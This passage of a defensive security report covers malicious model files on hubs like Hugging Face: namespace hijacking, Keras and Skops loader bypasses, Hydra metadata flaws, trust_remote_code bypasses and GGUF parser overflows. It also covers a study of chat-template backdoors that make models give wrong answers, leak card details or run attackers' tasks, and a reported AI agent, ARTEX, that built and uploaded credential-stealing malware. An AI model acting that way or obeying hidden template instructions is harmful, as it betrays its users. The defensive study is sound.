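HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an earlier and even more popular fake. The repository copied an OpenAI release, used a nearly identical description, and included a Python file that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. It had more than 200,000 downloads and was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories before the site removed it in May.

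A list of trusted publishers would have blocked both attacks, as long as the company took the account names from the publishers' own websites and not from search results on the hub. A rule about the format of the weights would not have blocked either attack, because the harmful code was in separate scripts.

### Abandoned account names

A model requested under the correct account name can still come from an attacker. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that anyone could register a Hugging Face account name after its owner had deleted the account. Programs usually request a model by account and model name, such as `SmallLab/translator`. If SmallLab deletes its account, an attacker can register the name and upload a malicious model at the same address.

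The attack is harder to notice if SmallLab first transfers the model to another company. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If SmallLab later deletes its account and an attacker takes the name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's model, with no error to alert users.

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of these account names, uploaded a model containing a hidden remote-access command, and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

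Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* quotes Garrett Calpouzos of the software security company Sonatype as saying that "names aren't provenance". He notes that some other software registries reserve deleted names so that attackers can't take them.

A trusted-publisher list of account names would have allowed the researchers' models, but a list of signing keys would have blocked them, since a new owner of the name `SmallLab` doesn't have the old owner's key. A list of keys only works for publishers who sign their models.

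### Pinning and mirroring

For unsigned models, a company can pin a revision, which means its programs request a specific saved version of a repository instead of the latest one. Hugging Face gives each version its own identifier. An attacker who takes over `SmallLab` can copy the model's name but can't practically create a different version with the same identifier, so the download would fail and an engineer would have to investigate.

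Pinning also protects against publishers who change a model after people have started to trust it. The two GGUF models in which Düzgün found a hidden Windows trojan came from an account called Mir2k. When Mir2k first published them, they had no means of starting the trojan. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), an update on 26 November made the models begin every reply with a command that would unpack and run the trojan. A company that had pinned an earlier revision would not have received that update, but its copy would still have contained the trojan. Engineers therefore need to inspect a revision before they pin it.

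Revision pinning relies on the hub to return the right files. The company can check this by recording the SHA-256 hash of each approved file, perhaps in its AI bill of materials, and comparing it with the hash of every downloaded copy.

For production systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend mirroring, which means copying the approved model to storage the company controls. A deleted account or a breach at the hub then can't affect later loads. The company should also search its programs for model names, including in default settings and comments, because one forgotten reference could still fetch a model from the hub.

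Pinning and mirroring also stop fixes from arriving automatically, so someone has to watch for new releases, review each one and update the approved hashes.

### How many public models have signatures

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often publishers signed their work in 2023. On Hugging Face, the study counted signatures on commits, which are individual changes to a repository.

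| Registry | Share signed | Valid signatures among those signed |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (containers) | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Only 296 of Hugging Face's 2.02 million commits that year had a valid signature, or about one in 6,800. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%.

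These figures predate the OMS standard and don't measure the kind of signing described above. A commit signature covers one change, while an OMS signature covers every file in the manifest. NVIDIA now signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalog, a practice CoSAI dates to March 2025.

Maven Central has a high signing rate because it requires signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that well-publicised attacks and new security standards had no measurable effect on signing. Hugging Face's publishers may therefore not start signing in large numbers unless the site requires it or does it for them. OpenSSF describes a prototype on Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload.

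Automatic signing is convenient, but if the hub holds the key, users can't detect changes that someone inside the hub made before signing. Attackers also target hubs. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, reports that Hugging Face confirmed a cyberattack in July 2026. If the model's author signs it before uploading, users can detect tampering at the hub by anyone.

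A company that accepted only models signed by their publishers would probably still exclude most models on Hugging Face. It can instead review an unsigned model, sign the approved copy with its own key, and have production check that signature. A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since the review, but gives no new information about who made them.

### When origin should change a file's tier

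A company should prohibit any file that fails an origin check, whatever its format. If a hash doesn't match or a pinned revision has disappeared, engineers should find out why before anyone loads the model.

An unknown author is a weaker reason to reject a safetensors file than to reject one that can run code when loaded. The decision should depend on what the model will be used for. A bank might let a stranger's model sort holiday photographs for its staff newsletter but not assess loans. A sandbox would contain an attack on the software that reads the file, but it wouldn't stop a tampered loan model from approving the wrong applications. Testing the model first would help, but could easily miss a phrase, known only to the attacker, that triggers the wrong approvals.

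Good provenance can justify allowing a pickle the company made itself, such as a scikit-learn model that is hard to convert. The company's build system should train the model without loading outside pickles and sign the result, and production should verify the signature immediately before loading the file. An attacker who could tamper with that build system could probably also insert code into the company's other software, so the pickle adds little risk.

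A pickle from another company should stay in the sandbox until engineers have converted it, even if the publisher is famous and the signature is valid. Someone who steals that publisher's key can sign a pickle that runs commands on every server that loads it without restrictions. With a signed safetensors file, they could usually only alter the model's behaviour.

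## Dispute: whether data-based formats can still run code

A ban on pickle protects a company only if the formats the company still allows can't run code. Supporters of a ban tend to assume that data-based formats can't. Digregorio and colleagues disagree about formats that rebuild a whole model. They found six ways to make two loaders for such formats run an attacker's code, though the developers of both loaders had advertised them as protection against this.

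### What the Milan researchers examined

Digregorio and colleagues reviewed the official documentation of five popular frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub). Among the hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. PyTorch Hub downloads a repository and runs its Python code without any automatic check.

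They then looked for loading methods that restore a whole model and are advertised as secure, and found two. Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, which blocks Python code saved in a Lambda layer (a layer that wraps a small custom function). Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, requires the user to approve any type of object that isn't already trusted. Both store the model's structure as JSON inside a ZIP archive. The researchers manually reviewed the source code of both and found three flaws in each.

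| Software | Flaw | CVE number | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | Loader accepts an ordinary Python function as a layer | CVE-2025-1550 | 3.9 |
| Keras | File can call Keras's own internal functions | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | 3.11.0 |
| Keras | Safe mode has no effect on older HDF5 files | CVE-2025-9905 | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | Loader fetches parts of objects that nobody approved | CVE-2025-54413 | 0.12.0 |
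| Skops | Loader checks one name and uses another | CVE-2025-54412 | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | Loader silently falls back to pickle | CVE-2025-54886 | 0.13.0 |

### How a JSON file runs a function

A `.keras` archive contains a `config.json` file that lists the model's layers. For each layer, the file names a Python module and a class inside it, which Keras imports. Before version 3.9, Keras didn't check that the named object was a layer, so a file could name a standard library function that starts other programs and supply the command as if it were the layer's input. Pickle performs the same two steps with its GLOBAL opcode, which fetches a named object, and its REDUCE opcode, which calls it.

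Keras's developers responded by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers got around this with a Lambda layer that refers to an existing function by name. Their test file used an internal Keras function that changes global settings to turn safe mode off, then called Keras's own loading function on a second model that contained code. JFrog's *Bypassing safe_mode Mitigation to Achieve Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a bypass that other researchers found independently. GitLab's advisory and Corgea's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* both list 3.11.0 as the version that blocked this method.

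Two of the Skops flaws came from a mismatch between what the user approved and what the loader did. In one, Skops checked the class named in the file but not the attribute the file specified. An attacker could start from a harmless object and follow a chain of attributes to Python's built-in functions, including those that run text as code. In the other, Skops showed the user a module and function name, but when loading it ignored the module and took the function from Python's `operator` module. The user could approve a name that looked like part of scikit-learn and instead load a function that can call any other function.

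Only four of the six flaws are direct evidence against data-based formats such as JSON. In the remaining two, the file contained code and the software failed to block it. Keras accepted the safe-mode setting for HDF5 files, an older format that can contain saved Python code, but never passed the setting to the code that loads them. When Skops created a model card (a page describing a model) from a file that wasn't a ZIP archive, it opened the file with joblib, which uses pickle.

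Those four flaws refute the claim that JSON makes a model safe to load. They don't show how common such flaws are, because the researchers examined two frameworks by hand rather than a representative sample. The researchers also didn't test safetensors or GGUF. But the CVE database had no entries for the `.keras` format before their work, so a lack of recorded flaws in a format may only mean that few people have looked.

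### Hugging Face's scanners

Scanners on a hub might catch a malicious file before it reaches a flawed loader. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six test files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. They did not disguise the attacks, each of which opened a command shell. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one, or none.

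Hugging Face ran four scanners. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and PickleScan flagged none of the files. The other two, from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, gave mixed results:

| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras: function accepted as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras: internal functions | Suspicious | No result | None |
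| Keras: HDF5 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops: unapproved attributes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops: mismatched names | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops: fallback to pickle | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer (`.keras` and HDF5) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (`.keras`) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer (`.keras` and HDF5) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

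The two "Safe" labels on malicious Skops files are the worst result. Neither company's scanner supported the format, and Hugging Face presented the lack of findings as a sign that the files were safe. PickleScan missed an ordinary malicious pickle because its name ended in `.skops`, but flagged the same file when the researchers changed the ending to `.pkl` or `.pt`.

JFrog's scanner gave the same verdict on harmless and malicious Lambda layers, so its "Unsafe" label reveals little about what a layer does. The label could still be useful to a company that bans Lambda layers. Eleven files are too few to estimate error rates, and the scanners may have improved since. The test does show that a company should read "no issue" as "not checked" unless the scanner's maker says it supports the format.

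### What users thought the settings did

The researchers also surveyed machine-learning practitioners without telling them the study was about security. The results cover only the 53 of 62 participants who had loaded or shared models. These participants rated how comfortable they would be running four short scripts that load a shared model, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Script | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried about code execution, of 53 |
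|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode off | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode on | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

Some of the extra comfort is reasonable, since both settings block simple attacks. But four of the eight people who still worried about Keras's safe mode were cybersecurity specialists. Of the 44 participants from other fields, 40 (91%) no longer saw code execution as a concern. Of all 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners, such as Hugging Face.

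The researchers recruited participants through social media and professional contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. Participants' ratings on a form also don't show what they would do at work. Still, an organisation that lets engineers decide when a Keras file is safe should expect many of them to rely on the setting's name.

### Whether safe mode is a security boundary

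Google's security team handled the Milan group's first two Keras reports as vulnerabilities but declined the third, about HDF5 files, marking it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier that developers promise to defend, so any way through it counts as a vulnerability. The team also said that a truly safe mode for loading such models in Python isn't really possible, but that Keras's developers might disagree.

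OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) reproduces a report that researchers sent to Keras, arguing that it should at least raise an error when it can't apply safe mode to a file. Keras's documentation already said that safe mode applied only to the newer Keras format, but none of the security researchers they asked had expected Keras to ignore the setting silently. Keras's developers went further than the report asked and extended safe mode to HDF5 files.

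Later flaws support Google's position. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) describes a layer that wraps a PyTorch model. In Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, the layer's JSON settings could include a pickle encoded as text, which Keras decoded and loaded without restrictions even in safe mode. A company that banned pickle files by name or by their first bytes would have let this pickle in, because it was stored as a string in a JSON file within a ZIP archive.

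In April 2026, the CVE Program's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) recorded another bypass. A `.keras` file could make Keras load a separate TensorFlow SavedModel from a location the attacker chose, and the attacker's code ran when the model made a prediction. The record lists versions before 3.13.2 as affected.

A simpler mistake followed three months later. Safe mode can be on, off or unset, and one check treated "unset" as "off", according to the CVE Program's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (2026). This affected programs that rebuilt a single layer or copied a model without first turning safe mode on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) lists 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as the fixed versions. However, 3.12.3 is still within the April record's affected range, so a company needs 3.15.0 or later to avoid all these flaws.

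Fixes also take time to reach users. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after it fixed the first flaw, but the second and third most downloaded versions were both from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

Google and Keras's developers are answering different questions. Each fix makes an attack harder, so a company that loads Keras files should keep safe mode on and install updates. But bypasses in both 2025 and 2026 suggest that safe mode alone can't justify loading a stranger's file alongside customer data.

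### SavedModel and ONNX

ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel describe a model as a graph of operations rather than storing Python functions by name. The danger depends on which operations the graph may contain.

Scanners recognise some of TensorFlow's thousands of functions, including plainly named ones such as `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov of Palo Alto Networks looked for less obvious ones. They had a language model search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for functions that a SavedModel file can store and that can read or write files, or send or receive data over a network, then checked the results by hand. They found that one function meant for printing messages can append text to any file, and one meant for debugging can send data to another computer.

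They combined such functions in two demonstrations built on a toy model that multiplies its input by five. The first reads a secret file and sends it to the attacker. The second downloads a program and adds it to the user's start-up settings, so it runs the next time the user opens a shell, even though no single operation in the model is an instruction to run it. Nabeel and Starov report that the hubs' scanners, which look for known names, missed some of these uses.

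Both demonstrations pass data through a Python function that TensorFlow doesn't save in the file, so the printed code would probably need changes to work on another person's machine. The danger remains because the operations that access files and networks are part of TensorFlow itself. SavedModel is safer than pickle only in that it doesn't let the file supply Python code.

ONNX has a much shorter list of operations, chosen for tensor arithmetic. According to Digregorio and colleagues, scikit-learn's documentation calls it the "most secure solution" for saving models, although converters still can't handle many scikit-learn models. Developers can add custom operators, but ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* explains that these can be in a separate compiled library, which the user's program has to register. The model file can only refer to a custom operator by name. If an engineer installs a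 library that came with a downloaded model, they are running third-party code, whatever the model's format.

The recent ONNX flaws involve reading files. Large ONNX models can keep their tensors in separate files and refer to them by path. ONNX's *External Data Security* describes how an attacker could use a link, a file-system entry that points to another file, to make such a path lead to a password file. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) records a flaw of this kind. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) records another, in which ONNX checked for symbolic links but missed hard links, which look like ordinary files. ONNX 1.21.0 fixed both.

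ONNX's security assurance case treats memory errors in parsing a hostile file as security problems, but not cases where a file only exhausts the machine's resources. It also warns that the project's reference implementation, which shows how each operation should behave, is not yet safe for production use with untrusted input. A company should therefore specify which program runs its ONNX files, as it would for safetensors.

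### Safetensors files with metadata that names a function

In January 2026, Unit 42 reported that three libraries could run code from a model's metadata even when the weights were in safetensors format. All three used Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra has a function that reads a name from a configuration, imports whatever the name refers to, and calls it with arguments from the same configuration. The three libraries' developers wanted the function to build their own classes, but it would call any Python function.

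| Library | Developer | Where an attacker could put the name | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | Settings file packed in the same archive as the weights | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | `config.json` beside the safetensors file | July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| FlexTok | Apple and EPFL, a Swiss university | `config.json`, or metadata inside the safetensors file | June 2025 |

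FlexTok matters most to the dispute because an attacker needed only a valid safetensors file to run code. The safetensors reader worked correctly and returned the metadata as text. FlexTok then turned the text into a configuration and passed it to Hydra. Another program could have read the tensors from the same file without running the attacker's code.

Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws by December 2025, and the developers of all three libraries have fixed them. But over 700 models on Hugging Face use NeMo's format, and NeMo's flaw had probably existed since 2020. Hugging Face didn't flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe.

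Hydra's fix is a list of forbidden names, but an attacker can avoid it by reaching the same function through another module that has imported it. NeMo's fix first checks the name against a list of allowed packages. It then imports the object and checks where it really came from, so that a dangerous function under a harmless name is rejected.

### Which files can choose code

The division between weights-only files and files that describe a whole model explains most of these results, but XGBoost is an exception. Its JSON files hold whole models, yet they contain only numbers and the shapes of decision trees, because the library fixes everything else. It is more accurate to ask how much choice a file has over the code that runs:

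| What the file can choose | Examples | Worst outcome described above |
|---|---|---|
| Tensors, or settings for a structure that the library fixes | safetensors, GGUF, XGBoost JSON | Memory errors in some readers |
| Operations from a short list | ONNX | Reading files outside the model's folder |
| Operations that include file and network access | SavedModel | Stealing files and installing programs |
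| Python functions or classes by name | `.keras`, Skops, Hydra configurations | Running any command |

Only the last group resembles pickle. Its loaders begin with the ability to import almost anything, and developers then try to forbid the dangerous cases. A safetensors reader has no such ability to restrict. Digregorio and colleagues are therefore right that a data-based format can't guarantee safe loading, but their evidence doesn't put safetensors in the same class as `.keras`. A library that treats safetensors metadata as a Hydra configuration does belong in the last group, whatever the file is called. (The table leaves out the chat templates that many GGUF files carry.)

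### Memory errors in parsers

A model file that can't specify code to run may still let an attacker take control of the program that reads it by exploiting bugs in that program. GGUF readers have the longest recent record of such bugs, partly because llama.cpp, the main one, manages memory manually.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a typical case, in which llama.cpp could calculate a size of 4 MB for a tensor that needed exabytes. Suppose a file declares a tensor of 2⁶² + 2²⁰ numbers, each four bytes long. Its true size is:

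4 × (2⁶² + 2²⁰) = 2⁶⁴ + 2²² bytes

A 64-bit number can't hold 2⁶⁴, so the computer drops that part and keeps 2²². The program then reserves only 2²² bytes, about 4 MB, and later writes beyond that space. An attacker who controls what the program writes, and can predict what lies next to the reserved space, may be able to run code.

OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) records a similar error in the code that loads a model's vocabulary. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an overflow in the main GGUF parser, but the fix was incomplete. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), a file could still make the parser write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of its buffer. Builds b8146 and later of llama.cpp include the fixes for all four.

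Memory errors can also leak data without running code. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) describes one such error, called Bleeding Llama. An attacker sends an Ollama server a GGUF file that declares a tensor larger than the file. While converting the model to a smaller number format, the server reads past the end of its buffer and copies other data from its memory into the new model. The attacker then tells the server to upload that model to a site they control. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

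Bugs also remain in the code that does a model's arithmetic. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the operations of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. Most were memory errors that gave no visible sign. A format that specifies operations and their settings gives an attacker more ways to reach such bugs than one that stores only weights.

Attacks that exploit memory errors usually depend on a particular version of a program, and an update stops them. A company that already patches its software promptly can manage this risk as it does the risk from images or PDF files.

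### Evidence that would settle the rest

The best public test of the GGUF parser produced no crashes or memory errors in 24 hours and more than 12 million runs. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered files to look for failures. They also deliberately altered sizes, offsets and other fields, and the parser rejected every such file. They caution that there may be undiscovered flaws outside the cases they covered.

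Running the same test on an old build of llama.cpp with a known flaw, such as one before b7824, would show how much this result means. If the fuzzer found the known overflow within a day, finding nothing in a current build in the same time would be good evidence; otherwise it would be weak evidence. An outside audit like the 2023 audit of safetensors would also help, because auditors can reason about sizes that a fuzzer may never try.

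Rewriting parsers in languages that prevent memory errors should remove most of the remaining danger in weights-only files, although code can still bypass those languages' protections. Ollama's developers used Go, which normally stops a program from reading past a buffer, but the faulty function relied on Go's `unsafe` package, which turns that protection off. A company choosing a parser should ask whether the code that handles untrusted sizes ever bypasses the language's checks.

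The Keras and Skops loaders ran as written, so a safer language would not have helped. Those formats need loaders that use a fixed table of permitted layers and never import a name from the file. If Keras adopted such a loader and skilled attackers then failed to break it for a year or two, the case for trusting `.keras` files would be much stronger.

The least explored risk is in libraries that read metadata. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. The number that pass text from a model file to Hydra's import function is unknown. A company can find out which of its own installed libraries do this by searching them for calls to `hydra.utils.instantiate` and checking where each configuration comes from.

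## Dispute: how much risk comes from the files beside the weights

A format rule applies to the file that holds the weights, but a model usually comes as a folder. Along with a safetensors file, the folder may contain a configuration file, a tokenizer, a chat template and Python files. Kellas and colleagues found that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle, which supports a rule about the weights. However, after the fake OpenAI release of May 2026, Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* reported that researchers saw the danger in executable files stored with a model, not in the weights. If they are right, a company could ban pickle and remain vulnerable to most new attacks.

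### How a configuration file runs Python

If the Transformers library has no code for a model's design, the author can add Python files, known as repository code, to the repository. The author also adds an `auto_map` entry to `config.json` that names a file and a class inside it. When a user loads the model, Transformers downloads the file, imports it and builds the model from that class.

Importing a Python file runs the commands in it, so an attacker doesn't need to supply a working class. Checkmarx, a software security company, gives the example of a configuration that names the class `SomeTokenizer` in `exploit.py`. The class doesn't exist, but the lookup fails only after Python has run the file. The tokenizer's configuration can also name a Python file, so the model itself can be genuine.

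The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether code from a model repository can run. It is off by default, and a library that encounters such code stops with an error and a request to inspect the file. If the user turns the setting on, the code runs with the user's full access to files, passwords and the network. The setting doesn't limit what the code can do or check that anyone has read it.

### Flaws that bypassed the setting

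Researchers found several ways in 2026 to run repository code while `trust_remote_code` was off. None of them depended on the format of the weights.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the most widely reported vulnerability of this kind, CVE-2026-4372. Transformers can download faster code for part of a model's arithmetic from a Hugging Face repository named in an internal setting, `_attn_implementation_internal`. The library copied every field of `config.json` into its own settings without checking which fields a model's author should control. An attacker could therefore add this field to `config.json` with the name of their own repository, and Transformers would download and import the Python package there.

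Pluto Security lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as vulnerable, but only on machines with the optional `kernels` package. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists every version before 5.3.0. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traced the flaw to a change made in August 2025, but 5.3.0 is the minimum safe version according to both sources.

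Hugging Face released version 5.3.0 on 4 March, within ten days of the report. The public record of the flaw appeared 81 days later, on 24 May. Until then, the only public notice was an item in the release notes that mentioned "a security vulnerability" among routine fixes. A company that updates only when an advisory is published would have stayed exposed all that time.

Pluto Security counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions over about six months, but only 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`:

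1.7 million ÷ 232 million = 0.7%

Most of those Transformers installations were therefore probably safe. Pluto Security replies that `kernels` is common on GPU servers, which often hold valuable passwords. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists a 0.032% estimated probability of exploitation as of June, and Pluto Security describes no real attack using the flaw.

A related flaw became public on 3 June. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a LightGlue model could contain a nested configuration whose value for `trust_remote_code` overrode the user's, so an attacker could allow code to run without the user's permission. The entry lists version 5.2.0 as affected, which also predates the March fix.

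In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) described similar flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a repository but loaded the code in a later step, so any file that the check missed and the loader found would run.

The simplest attack used a file named `None.py`. If a user doesn't ask for custom code, Python represents the missing name as `None`. The loader added `.py` to this value and looked for a file with that name, but the check didn't look for that file. A repository containing `None.py` could run an attacker's code and still return a working model, with no change to its configuration.

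Another attack relied on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration first and the remaining files about 0.3 seconds later, so an attacker could add custom code to the repository between the two requests. Suppose a repository has 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly over 86,400 seconds. The average number caught by one change is:

10,000 × 0.3 ÷ 86,400 = 0.035

The attacker would need about 29 such changes for each expected victim, which is feasible for someone who controls a popular repository. Pinning a revision prevents this attack because both requests then fetch the same version, but it doesn't prevent the `None.py` attack.

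Loading a model from a company's own storage could be less safe than loading it from the hub. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* describes how diffusers skipped the check when it loaded a local copy, so any custom component in that folder ran without permission. The setting would not have protected a company that had mirrored a model without reading its Python files.

Diffusers 0.38.0, released at the end of April, fixed all of these flaws. Zaban and Shani also reported that some ways of loading a model in Transformers could fetch newer repository code than the user had approved. The library prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged that flaw.

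### A malicious model with no weights

On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog reported a Hugging Face account that published password-stealing code disguised as models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, working for an unidentified person, had built, uploaded and tested the files.

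The fake model `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` had three ways to run its code: an `auto_map` entry, two malicious pickle files, and a chat template written to break out of its restricted engine. Up-to-date software with default settings would have blocked all three, because `trust_remote_code` is off, PyTorch 2.6 and later won't load the pickles, and Transformers restricts what templates can do. Some servers process templates without that restriction and would have been vulnerable to the chat template.

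Five hours later the same account published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which contained no weights. Transformers runs repository code before it reads any weights, so the attack didn't need them. Hugging Face displayed no warning, and a pickle scanner would have had nothing to scan. A rule that rejects pickle files would also have allowed the repository. Requiring a valid safetensors file would have blocked it, but the attacker could have met that requirement by adding a tiny safetensors file.

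The code collected passwords and access tokens from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A firewall that allows normal traffic to Hugging Face would not have flagged the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from the site but blocking uploads. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The only known victim was the agent's own machine, which ran the code during a test and published its operator's keys.

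### Why a restricted template engine isn't enough

Every time a user sends a message, a chat template runs and adds markers showing who wrote each part of the conversation. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops.

Early template attacks tried to run commands on the computer. CVE-2024-34359, for example, affected a Python version of llama.cpp that processed templates without restrictions. A restricted engine prevents such attacks by blocking the template's access to Python's more powerful functions. It can't stop the template from adding text, since that is the template's purpose.

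An attacker can write a chat template that adds an instruction to the model's input, perhaps only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. The user sees the question and the answer but not the instruction.

A test for forbidden functions will miss a template that only adds an instruction. In Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, the sample test for GGUF templates runs the template in a restricted engine and reports a problem only if the engine raises a security error, which an added instruction doesn't cause. The test also supplies no conversation, so code triggered by a phrase in a user's message won't run, even if that code would try to escape the engine.

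### How well hidden instructions work

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how reliably models obey such instructions. They altered the templates of 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and left the weights unchanged. In each altered template, a hidden instruction appeared only if the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase:

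- without the phrase: output = normal text
- with the phrase: output = hidden instruction + normal text

To test accuracy, the researchers used factual questions from a standard dataset and the trigger "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but incorrect answers. They ran 500 questions under each of four conditions, combining a clean or altered template with the presence or absence of the phrase:

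18 models × 4 conditions × 500 questions = 36,000 answers

This design separates the effect of the attack from the effect of the phrase. Neither the phrase nor the altered template made much difference alone; the average change was 1.7 percentage points. Together they cut average accuracy from 89.6% to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest".

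In other tests, the instructions were to include an attacker's web address or, for agents (models that can use tools such as email), to carry out an attacker's task. The agent results below come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks.

| What the hidden instruction asked for | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A visible web address | 0% | 90% |
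| A web address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| A web address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| An attacker's task, Mistral-8B | At most 0.8% | 61% |
| An attacker's task, GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.8% | 69% |
| An attacker's task, Qwen3-8B | At most 0.8% | 19% |

The attack also worked in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four programs for running models. Fogel and colleagues compared the programs using only three of the 18 models, and average success rates in the other three programs differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5%. A larger comparison would probably give similar results, since each program applies the template before the model processes any input.

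Existing defences against hidden instructions mostly failed because they check users' messages or documents, while the template adds its text elsewhere. On another set of agent tasks, one defence reduced how often Mistral-8B followed the hidden instructions from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task.

Two demonstrations with real agent software had consequences more serious than a wrong answer. A shopping agent sent the user's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally. A coding agent, asked to make an application "production ready", added a link to an attacker's script to the web page it was building. These trials are small, but they show that a sandbox around the model doesn't solve the problem, because the damage comes from actions the agent has permission to take or from code that people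 later run elsewhere.

Fogel and colleagues expect more capable models to be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. Their evidence is a correlation, and Qwen3-8B is a partial exception. It often focused on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, but the researchers don't consider either a real defence.

The study shows that the attack works once a victim has installed an altered template, but it doesn't measure how often victims install one. *BadTemplate* (2026), which uses the same method to manipulate models that classify text, also describes an experimental attack.

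Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and found that its scanners raised no warning. A company can do better by comparing a downloaded template with the original author's, since the added lines are readable text. This will cause some false alarms, because many organisations legitimately edit templates to add their own instructions. Scanners could instead look for suspicious patterns, such as code that searches for a specific phrase and then adds a system instruction, but an attacker could disguise the phrase.

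### The Malspark scan

The best evidence on real template attacks comes from a scan that Düzgün ran for the website Malspark on 26 November 2026. It covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious GGUF models, about one in every 650,000 repositories. Two accounts had published all five.

| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | What the altered template did |
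|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Made the model start every reply with a command that launches a hidden program |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | Told an agent to download and run a script when the user typed "What is" |

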